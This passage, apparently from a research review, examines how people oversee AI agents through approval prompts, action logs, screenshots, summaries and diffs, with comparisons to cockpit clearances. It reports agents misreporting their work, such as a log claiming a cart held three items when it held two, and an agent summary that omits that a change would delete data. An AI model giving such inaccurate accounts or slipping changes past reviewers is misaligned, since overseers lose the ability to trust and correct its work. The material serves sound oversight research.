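Forty-eight people then tested the schedule by supervising a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the extra checks. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to review.

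The benefit depended on where the error was. Extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Every task in the main comparison contained an error. At the error rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of real runs would have none, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs, so the average saving over all runs would be smaller than 13.5%.

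### Time saved and harm blocked

Both experiments found that an intermediate number of checks saved time, though they started from opposite extremes. Zhou and colleagues added checks to a process that had only one, at the end, while Yan started with a prompt for every action and used a filter to remove nearly half of them, with no clear downside. Only Yan measured whether people stopped actions they had not asked for. Most of Zhou's participants agreed that the extra checks helped to prevent harmful errors, but the experiment did not test this, because its tasks contained only ordinary mistakes, such as picking the wrong ingredient.

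The scheduling model should not be the only basis for deciding when an agent asks for approval. It assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, which is not true of a sent email or a deleted database. It also places checks later for more reliable agents, so a very good agent would send the email before asking. Finally, the model assumes that users always recognize an error when they check a result. In the early observations, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, and even the most successful group in Yan's study let through 40% of the excess actions.

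More involvement does not necessarily make people better judges either. In an experiment with 248 people, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that users who helped plan and carry out everyday tasks could fix some of the agent's errors. But their trust did not track whether the outcome was right, possibly because plausible plans misled them, and the extra work lowered their confidence in their own decisions.

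Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts only for lost time, and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Like swiping or typing to confirm, a mandatory check is worth the time for an email that contains a customer database but not for a lunch invitation, so a rule based on an email's contents would make more sense than one that covers all email.

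## Action logs, screenshots and live views

Anyone who checks a browser agent's work, during the task or at the end, needs a record of what it did. Much of the evidence on how well people use such records comes from Magentic-UI, an open-source research system from Microsoft whose agent browses websites, runs code and handles files.

### What the reviewer sees

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a screen with text on the left and the agent's browser on the right. It offers several views of the same task:

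- **Plan:** a few steps in plain language, which the user can edit before accepting.
- **Action log:** a line or more of text for each click, search or scroll, often with the agent's reason for it.
- **Summaries:** a short account of each completed step, which the user can expand to see the actions.
- **Live view:** the web page as the agent works on it. The user can take over at any time.
- **Screenshots:** pictures of the browser at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching picture.

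The plan, log and summaries are the agent's own account of its work, while the live view and screenshots show the page itself.

Approval prompts are a separate feature. The developer marks each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires a yes or no from the user, scrolling never does, and another AI model decides whether a button click does. Of 12 people who tried the system, six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted it for payments. Four wanted a third answer besides yes and no.

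### Small errors in a long log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first study appears to use the same sessions as the separate paper by Mozannar and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

In that study, participants ran three agent tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could step in whenever they liked, but 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were still wrong.

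The one faulty pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the right total. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

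Errors like these are easy to miss because most of a log is irrelevant. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) manually reviewed 96 browser tasks and found that agents took about 12 steps on average, of which only three mattered for checking the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends. A reviewer doesn't know in advance which three steps to read. Longer jobs are harder to review. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes desktop tasks in which the relevant details may be scattered across hundreds of screenshots and log entries.

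Some participants also noticed a possible problem but carried on. One saw that the agent was not taking aquarium prices from the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three kinds of summary

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to shorten the trace without hiding its errors. Participants imagined that they were returning to a finished task and had to judge whether the agent's answer was right. The researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand, all with links to highlighted screenshots, and kept the full trace available:

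- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a paragraph explaining the answer, with citations that opened the supporting screenshots
- a specification, which listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family with museum passes would bring no guests

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
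|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

For some questions, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgment.

The comparison favors the specification, but only weakly. Each figure for wrong answers is based on 23 judgments, and the flowchart and specification differ by only six (9 and 15). Each kind of summary also had its own three questions, and the errors in the specification's questions may have been easier to spot. People spent longer with the specification and checked the original trace more often while using it, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore come from the trace, which the summaries were supposed to replace.

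Participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least on average. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace ranked highest on average because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." He et al. suspected that plausible plans had misled participants in their own study in much the same way.

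A sensible process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because most wrong answers have one too. "Open the recipe site, find the appetizers, save the ones with tuna" is a good plan whether or not the agent scrolls down to see all the recipes. In the first study the agent often didn't scroll down, and the plan would not have shown this. If, for example, half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, then seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%.

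The supporting evidence can also mislead people. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the screenshots showed the facts they would have looked for themselves. But a trace contains only the pages the agent visited, so it omits any better source the agent never opened. Other participants checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

More detail would include a faulty step but make it hard to find among dozens of sound ones. A summary of the process is easy to read but leaves out how well the agent carried out each step. Without any account of the process, one participant found the context in the specification "very torn apart", and three had trouble following the order of events in the citations. Participants wanted an overview that led quickly to the details.

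*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared an automated checker's verdicts with human ones and found that they agreed less on the agent's process than on its outcome in all three settings. This is another reason to start from what a correct answer requires.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested a design that combined the specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement with a green check if it was met, a yellow question mark if unknown, or a red cross if contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant line of the log and the highlighted part of a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with a copy of the ordinary display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

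Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of the data:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) ÷ s

The effect size, g, is the average with the new display minus the average with the old one, divided by the standard deviation of the two groups combined and multiplied by J, a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. By the convention the researchers follow, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds and J was 0.97, so g = 0.97 × (230 − 271) ÷ 62, or about −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, a typical person who succeeded with the new display was faster than about three-quarters of those who succeeded with the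 old one.

| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The two middle rows use a version of the formula for paired data, because each participant used both displays.

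The new design's apparent speedup in finding errors is promising but uncertain, because the interval for the difference includes zero. The comparison also excludes errors that people missed. Across all answers, the new design saved only 12 seconds.

Accuracy was higher with the new display, but people caught no more wrong answers with it. The published averages imply that people judged 24 wrong answers with each display and caught 13 (54%) both times. The whole gain came from right answers, of which people rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

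Meanwhile, people became more confident about the errors they missed. With the new design, their average confidence was 4.82 when they accepted a wrong answer and 4.23 when they correctly rejected one. The green checks are a likely cause. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check, which made the mistake more convincing. A checklist based on an independent record might do better, as with the consequence screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, but the researchers didn't test one in this study.

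The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. It also assumes that the 22 missed errors are independent, but some came from the same person, so the true uncertainty is larger. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were also overconfident. They missed 43 of 71 silent defects and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of those they missed. That study did not compare displays, so it can't show whether good summaries make the problem worse.

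Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Programmers rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. Employers could ask reviewers the same question, although reviewers might exaggerate if they thought they would be judged on their answers.

A study of 12 people can show how a display fails, but it is too small to measure accurately how much the display helps. Even if all the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the difference in catch rates would be about 28 percentage points, so the new design could be much better or much worse than the old one at exposing errors. The participants also all worked for a large technology company and had used agents before, so other users might do worse. Generating the summaries automatically would introduce more mistakes.

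### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

Reviewers can also watch the agent as it works. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages with "dark patterns", designs that push or trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing and an extra product added to the cart at checkout.

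The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one such trick, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. To oversee Operator, participants watched a recording that showed its text beside its actions in the browser. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

When Operator worked with no one watching, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Averaging the published rates for each group of tasks gives the following:

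| Tasks | Avoided the trick alone | Avoided it while watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tricks that Operator avoided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 tricks where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

Tang and colleagues write that watching reduced people's susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in 10, ties at 100% in four and declines in two.

The first row is weak evidence about human oversight because, if the recordings resembled Operator's earlier runs, a viewer could avoid those 11 tricks by letting the video play. The other five tasks are a better test. The share who avoided the trick rose from 33% to 80% for the pre-ticked box, and from 45% to 82% for a consent box with confusing wording. But only a third of viewers avoided a data-sharing clause buried in long terms and conditions, and only a quarter avoided unnecessary registration, compared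 with 40% of people working alone. With about 11 people per figure, that last difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants often avoided a trick without recognizing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This is a sensible precaution, but every website contained a trick, so the study could not measure how often participants would stop on a harmless one. Skipping a video is also easier than giving up on a purchase.

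Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of the tasks they did alone. This difference could be due to chance, so the interviews are stronger evidence that watching narrowed attention.

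The split screen also took effort to follow. Eight people said they often missed actions while switching between the text and the browser, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Salerno and colleagues similarly conclude from interviews with software practitioners that an agent's displayed reasoning helps only people who can keep up with it and understand it.

These were short recordings in a session of about an hour. People would probably find it harder to watch an agent all day, and many would not want to. One Magentic-UI user said watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

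### Pictures and text as evidence

A screenshot's main advantage is that the agent didn't write it. The pizza log was wrong about the cart, and the browser would have shown this. *VeriCUA* (2026), which tests AI models as checkers of other agents' work, gives similar examples. In one, an agent recommended a park in a well-written answer, but a map from 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. Two of three automated judges passed the answer.

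A screenshot that contradicts the agent's claim helps only if the reviewer looks at it. In the second Magentic-UI study, several participants didn't open all the screenshots when more than one supported a claim. Text is quicker to search, can give the agent's reasons, and works with a screen reader. In the first study, four people preferred the visual parts of the display and one preferred the text, but nobody measured which helped them find more errors.

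Screenshots can also omit the fact needed to judge the agent's work. Some of Magentic-UI's screenshots showed a page before it had loaded, or missed text further down that the agent had cited, and the researchers had to replace them by hand. Other facts may never appear on the screen. In another example from *VeriCUA*, an agent put a playback queue in the right order, but only the app's database could confirm it, and two other judges wrongly failed the run.

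A clear screenshot may not support the agent's conclusion. *EVIDENT* (2026) separates three questions: whether an answer looks useful, whether the agent saw the necessary evidence, and whether that evidence supports its claims. For example, a screenshot can accurately show an aquarium's adult ticket price while the agent's total for a family still depends on a guess about the youth price.

One remedy is to let reviewers interact with the page. The system built by Zhang and colleagues finds the pages an answer is based on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. A reviewer who sees that the agent searched in the wrong city can correct the search there. In a study with 14 people, the system reduced the time and effort spent on tasks they completed correctly, but this isn't evidence that they caught more errors. In a separate test, the software missed about 14% of the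 relevant pages, and a reviewer who trusted its selection would not know to look for them.

None of these studies compared how many errors one group found in a text record of an agent's work with how many another group found in pictures of the same work. They give good reasons to put a screenshot next to the claim it supports, but they don't show whether text or pictures help people find more errors.

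### Finished results and actions still to come

The second and third Magentic-UI studies tested only the checking of finished answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* distinguishes this work from setting limits in advance, planning with the agent and monitoring it in real time. Someone checking a finished answer can take their time, search the web and reject the answer, though some work must then be repeated. Approval prompts usually interrupt another activity and require people to judge a result that does not exist yet. Checking afterwards is also too late if the agent has already sent an email or made a payment.

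The 54% catch rate therefore can't be used to predict how well people review approval prompts. They might do better with a prompt because it concerns a single action, or worse because they spend a few seconds on it instead of four minutes. Also, half of the answers in the study were wrong, which would be unusual in everyday approvals.

Parts of a trace could still be useful before an action. A prompt to pay for the pizza order could show a current picture of the cart beside the user's request, so that the user could see the missing item before paying. This would be more dependable than a live view, which helps only someone who is looking at the right moment. It would also help people returning from something else, since two participants in the first study found it hard to pick up a task again after leaving it. A picture would be less useful for approving an edit to a long document, because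 a picture of the current page would not show what the agent was about to change.

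## Diffs of code, documents and settings

A diff shows what would change, and developers have used diffs to review each other's code for decades. Gullstrand Heander (2025), in *Towards Modeling and Improving Human Centered Code Review*, notes that code review tools still center on a text diff much like the early ones. As a result, researchers know a fair amount about how many defects people find in code diffs, but much less about diffs of anything else.

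### How software makes a diff

The usual method treats each version of a file as a list of lines and looks for the longest series of lines that both versions contain in the same order. Everything else in the old version counts as removed, and everything else in the new version counts as added. If the old file has the lines A, B, C, D and the new one has A, C, X, D, the longest shared series is A, C, D, so the diff marks B as removed and X as added. For an old version of m lines, a new version of n lines and a shared series of L lines:

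marked lines = m + n − 2L

In the example, that is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2.

The method ignores what the lines mean. A line with one changed character appears as a removal and an addition, just like a completely rewritten line, though many tools also highlight the changed characters. A moved block appears as removed in one place and added in another, so a small edit inside it is easy to miss. *BDiff* is one attempt to recognize changes to whole blocks. The same change can also have several correct diffs, because the two versions may share several equally long series of lines. *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (2024) shows that the standard methods can produce a confusing diff, and proposes letting developers correct it before they send it to reviewers.

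To save space, most tools show only the changed lines and a few unchanged lines around them. A reviewer can usually open the rest of the file with one click, but needs a reason to do so.

### A harmless line with a harmful effect

Suppose an agent proposes this change to a script that writes weekly reports, with the explanation "Save reports next to the data":

```
  11   INPUT_DIR = "/data/inputs"
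- 12   WORK_DIR = "/data/tmp"
+ 12   WORK_DIR = "/data"
  13   LOG_LEVEL = "info"
```

The new line only names a different folder. But line 140, which the agent did not change, is `shutil.rmtree(WORK_DIR)`. It deletes the working folder and everything in it when the script finishes. Until now it has deleted temporary files, but after the change it would delete all the data.

A reviewer can study an accurate, complete diff and still miss a delocalized defect, which is one that people can find only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the code. Showing more context would help if the tool chose the right lines, such as every line that uses a changed name. *CG-Diff* (2026) takes a related approach and arranges changes by which functions call each other. One participant in its user study already followed references by hand when reviewing unfamiliar code, using an editor.

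### Effects and instructions

A diff can show the effects of a command, which a prompt showing only the command does not. For example, `sed -i 's/enabled: true/enabled: false/' config/*.yml` changes "enabled: true" to "enabled: false" in every settings file in a folder. An agent might propose it to switch off a banner on a website, but the command would also switch off nightly backups if they use the same setting. To notice this from the command alone, the reviewer would have to remember which files contain "enabled: true". A diff would list every affected line, including the one for backups.

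The software could make such a diff by running the command on a copy of the files. Even then, a diff of code shows only how the file changes. The reviewer still has to imagine what the program will do when it runs, as in the example of the deleted data.

A dry run can show more than a diff, because it works out what a command would do without doing it. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud servers and databases, has a "plan" command that compares a company's written configuration with what already exists and lists everything Terraform would create, change or destroy. Some cloud services can encrypt a database only when they create it. If an agent changes `encrypted = false` to `encrypted = true`, the diff of the configuration looks like a security improvement, but the plan shows that Terraform would destroy the database and create an empty one. The cloud account may change between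 the plan and the real run, so users can save a plan and have Terraform carry out only that plan, much as Kodathala and colleagues propose for agents' actions in general.

Word processors can track changes, marking the edited words instead of whole lines. A lawyer can see at once that a draft now caps damages at $10,000 instead of $1 million. However, an edit made with tracking switched off leaves no mark, so comparing the two saved versions is safer when an agent has edited the document. An edit can also change the meaning of text it doesn't touch. If the agent widens the definition of "Products" in the first clause, every later clause that uses the word covers more goods, though none of them shows a mark.

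The diff for a setting may be a single line, such as "Who can view this folder: my team → anyone with the link". This is easy to understand, but a reader can't judge how serious the change is without knowing what the folder already contains.

### Actions with no useful diff

Reading private data, such as the messages and bank transactions in Yan's experiment, changes nothing, so a diff of the action would be empty. The harm comes from the agent obtaining the data and where it may send it, so an approval prompt would have to show which records the agent would read and what it could do with them.

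Sending a message has the opposite problem. All of the text is new, so a diff would mark every word without showing the reviewer which parts matter. Whether the message is harmful often depends on who receives it. The diff in the invoice example accounted for this by comparing what the auditor held before and after, but ordinary email software keeps no record of what each recipient already has. For a payment, a diff of the bank balance would show the amount but not whether the payee is correct. For all these actions, showing the exact recipient and contents is more useful than showing a comparison.

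### How many planted defects reviewers find

In three experiments, researchers planted defects in code changes and asked developers to review the diffs. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli) gave 50 people, nearly all professionals, one small change and two large ones. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) varied whether a defect was in the first or the last of five files, with 106 participants. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) planted two security flaws and told some of its 150 participants to look for security problems.

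| Experiment | Defect | Found under better conditions | Found under worse conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | Two values passed in the wrong order | 76% (small change) | 32% and 38% (large change) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Discount rule omits one customer level | 61% (first file) | 36% (last file) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing "break" statement | 52% (first file) | 43% (last file) |
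| Braz and colleagues | Private data written to a log | 46% (told to look for security flaws) | 3% (not told) |
| Braz and colleagues | Outdated protection for passwords | 61% (told to look for security flaws) | 21% (not told) |

Reviewers had to leave a comment that identified the defect, which is harder than refusing a change that seems wrong, so the figures in the table are not quite catch rates. The changes also contained more defects than usual, and the participants did not know the code. Even so, the table suggests that a diff alone is a modest safeguard, and that factors largely unrelated to its layout can matter a great deal.

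In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found 59% of the planted defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. Different defects explain part of that gap, but the swapped values in the table are the same kind of mistake each time. Reviewers also read the largest change faster, covering its 490 lines at about 20 lines a minute, compared with about four lines a minute for the 31 lines of the small change. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded reviewers or just discouraged them. Reviewers always saw the small change first, but they did about as badly on the swapped values in the first large review as in the second, so tiredness probably explains little of the drop.

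Delocalized defects were the hardest to find in large changes. By the published averages, people found 27% of them, compared with 38% of other defects, even though the diff contained everything they needed. People with better working memory tended to find more of the delocalized defects, but not more of the others. In the script that deletes the data, by contrast, the decisive line is outside the diff.

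Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions into one diff. This reduces the number of prompts but makes each one longer, and people find a smaller share of the defects in a long diff. Unrelated changes, at least, should go in separate requests. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports an experiment with 28 developers in which splitting up mixed changes led to fewer false alarms, though reviewers found no more of the real defects.

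Moving the discount error from the first file to the last had a large effect on whether participants found it, but the effect of moving the missing "break" was small enough to be due to chance. Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Almost three-quarters thought position had not affected whether they found the defects.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 real pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer asks a project to accept. Of the files shown first, 56.7% later appeared in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those shown thirtieth. The gap is small, and position may not be the only cause, because only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so an agent that names a new file also influences where the reviewer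 sees it. A tool could list the riskiest files first, provided the agent does not decide which files are riskiest.

**Instructions.** Telling developers to look for security flaws made the biggest difference. Of the 33 who were not told to, one noticed that the code wrote private data to a log, and that developer worked at a bank that sent out warnings about this mistake. Adding a security checklist to the instruction brought no further improvement, even when it listed only points relevant to the change. An approval prompt could similarly ask a specific question, such as "Could this expose customer data?" But people might stop noticing a question that appeared on every prompt, and the experiment could not test this because each developer did only one review.

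Diff tools can show the old and new versions side by side or combine them in a single column. *Assessing textual source code comparison* (Cossio Chavalier, Sandoval Alcocer and Bergel, 2020) compared the two layouts in a controlled experiment and found no significant difference. *An Eye-Tracking Study on the Use of Split/Unified Code Change Views* (2023), which had 12 participants, reports less visual strain with the single column but again no significant differences. A study that small could miss a useful advantage, but there is no good reason yet to prefer either layout for catching harmful changes.

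### What made programmers look again

Reviewers in those experiments knew their job was to find faults. *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake and colleagues, comes closer to ordinary work with an agent, where people mainly want to finish the task. The agent's edits went straight into the file, so the study tested how people check an agent's code but didn't test a diff display.

The 36 participants each did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. Each round had one correct result, one silent defect and one visible failure. Before handing in the code, participants had to run basic checks, which the silent defects passed. The instructions explained that passing did not prove the code correct. In a billing task, for example, the silent defect was that the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

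People fixed 39% of the silent defects overall, but the rate ranged from 9 of 12 in the billing task to 1 of 12 in a task about merging overlapping classes. In the merging task, the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A diff would probably have helped little there, because the agent had written the whole function and every line would have appeared as new.

In 65 of the 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, people went beyond the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested something that the task's requirements made risky, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They recognized it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways. A record that a reviewer ran some tests therefore gives an employer only weak evidence of a good review.

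A visible failure made people start checking again, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one, so a larger study is needed to test whether one success is enough to restore complacency.

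Seeing their own results may have had a more lasting effect. After the first round, participants learned which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One said, "I thought I had done well on all three." They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Each person also encountered the three kinds of outcome in the same order in both rounds, so some may have guessed where the next silent defect would be.

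Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for signs of careful checking in gaze and physiological data. Eye movements differed between fixed and missed defects in the pooled data, but the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish fixed from missed defects, and the heart signal from the smart glasses was too noisy to use. The simpler measures of time and typing were more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, although the repair itself must account for some of the extra time. They also went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, probably because they were reading or thinking.

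### Reviews of AI-written changes

Many people check an agent's code by running it instead of reading it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53% of surveyed researchers described running the code to see whether it worked, and 19% described reading it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of code before running it, and 99% had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Running code is a sensible test when mistakes are easy to undo, but if a script deletes the wrong data, running it reveals the mistake only after the data is gone.

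On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, people seem to review AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review, but human-written pull requests often have none either. In projects that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones, by the published counts. Comments directed at an AI agent, such as instructions to fix something, made up 26% of human comments on AI-written changes and 2% on human-written ones. The records don't show when someone read a diff and accepted it without commenting, and they include a bare "looks good" as a review.

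Reviewers don't seem to approve AI-written code more readily than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers followed AI-written changes with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than they did other changes. They also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so the extra fixes may only mean that these developers were busier. Because neither study planted defects, they can't show what share of defects reviewers catch.

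### Diffs and prose summaries

No published experiment appears to have shown some reviewers a diff and others a prose summary of the same change, then counted the harmful changes each group refused. The closest is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), in which 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when the program runs. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, a d′ of only about 0.6. Adding plain-language explanations did not help overall. Everyone could see the code, so the experiment tested prose as an addition to code rather than as a replacement for it.

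An explanation also gives the reviewer something else to check. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased people's workload, and attributed this to the effort of comparing the AI's output with their own understanding.

Pull requests usually combine a diff with a description. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) found that developers value explanations of a change's purpose, which a diff can't show. Agents' descriptions are generally accurate, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that they match the code slightly better than people's descriptions do. But a description can match a change well overall and still omit the one line that matters, whereas a diff includes every changed line.

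Whether a summary works better than a diff probably depends on who writes the summary and what they know. For the script that writes weekly reports, the summary "This will delete everything in /data when the script finishes" would be far more useful than the diff. The agent's own summary, "Save reports next to the data", would be worse than the diff because it omits the change of working folder. A fair experiment would have to include both kinds of summary.

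## Voice, text and graphics in the cockpit

None of the experiments described so far gave people a spoken request. Aviation researchers have tested spoken requests for decades, because pilots receive instructions by voice over the radio or, increasingly, as text on a screen (data link). The pilot has to judge each instruction and accept or refuse it, and sometimes a flight computer can carry it out when the pilot presses a button. Most of the aviation experiments measured how accurately pilots repeated an instruction, how quickly they answered or where they looked, and only a few checked whether pilots refused a bad instruction.

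### Accepting or refusing a clearance

A clearance is an instruction from air traffic control about an aircraft's route, height or speed. When a controller gives one by radio, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes in this "readback". One transmission can contain several instructions. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation (1998), a controller tells a crew to slow down, turn to a new heading, descend to 15,000 feet, reset the altimeter and contact another controller on a new frequency.

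Misunderstandings over the radio can be disastrous. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM jumbo jet began its takeoff without clearance and collided with a Pan Am jumbo jet, killing 583 people. Helleberg and Wickens write in *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance* (2003) that miscommunication by voice played a significant role.

*Re-examination of Mixed Media Communication* (Dunbar, McGann and colleagues, 2001) describes how data link works in a Boeing 747-400. A chime sounds, and a pilot opens the message, chooses "accept", "reject" or "standby", and presses a second button to confirm. For some clearances, a "load" button copies the details into the flight computer, so the pilots don't have to type them in.

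This closely resembles an agent's approval prompt, because in both cases the person answering is often busy with something else and software may act on a "yes" at once. But a pilot has more reason to say yes than someone reviewing an agent's work, because controllers' instructions are nearly always sound and pilots normally have to follow them.

### Hearing and reading the same instructions

Helleberg and Wickens asked 15 flight instructors to fly a simulator alone while following instructions with two to six items each. The instructions came as synthetic speech, as text on a screen beside the instruments, or both at once. The pilots read back each instruction, carried it out and called out any other aircraft they saw through the window. They could take notes on a clipboard, except on a final flight when they had to remember the spoken instructions.

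| Format | Readback errors | Time to spot other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, with notes | 10% | 38 s |
| Text | 3% | 30 s |
| Voice and text | 4% | 34 s |
| Voice, from memory | 20% | 36 s |

The error rates are per item, so a pilot reading back five-item messages would make about one mistake every two messages when using voice with notes, and about one every seven when using text. Pilots also kept closest to the assigned heading and altitude when they had only text. Three mechanisms could explain these results.

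Pilots have to hold a spoken message in working memory or write it down, whereas text stays on the screen. This is the clearest explanation for the readback errors, which doubled when pilots flew without clipboards. That flight always came last, so tiredness may have added to the errors, but the flight also repeated the pilot's first route, which should have made it easier.

**Competition for visual attention.** In this experiment, spoken instructions took up more of the pilots' visual attention than text did, because the pilots wrote them down. They spent about 14% of the time looking at the clipboard when instructions came by voice, compared with 11% looking at the text display when they had one. Glances at the clipboard were also longer, at 2.1 seconds compared with 1.3. Text ought to have interfered more than speech, because flying is mostly a visual task and Wickens had argued since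 1980 that people combine a visual task with a spoken one more easily than with another visual one.

A sound pulls attention away from what a person is doing, even when that task is more important. Pilots who received messages as both speech and text looked at their instruments and the text display about as much as pilots who received text alone, but they flew less accurately. Messages in every format began with the same beep, so the speech itself probably caused the extra disruption.

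Helleberg and Wickens attribute pilots' slower spotting of other aircraft partly to time spent looking down at the clipboard. This explanation is somewhat doubtful, because pilots still took 36 seconds when they relied on memory and had no notes to write, close to the 38 seconds they took with a clipboard. Listening to an instruction and trying to remember it may have slowed them as much as writing did, although the 36-second figure is imprecise.

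Interruption also appears in accident prevention data. Helleberg and Wickens cite an analysis of 107 incidents in which something drew a crew away from its task. Communication was the distraction in 68 of them. A spoken request from an agent may likewise distract someone in the middle of a delicate job, who could leave a silent text prompt until later.

### When speech helps

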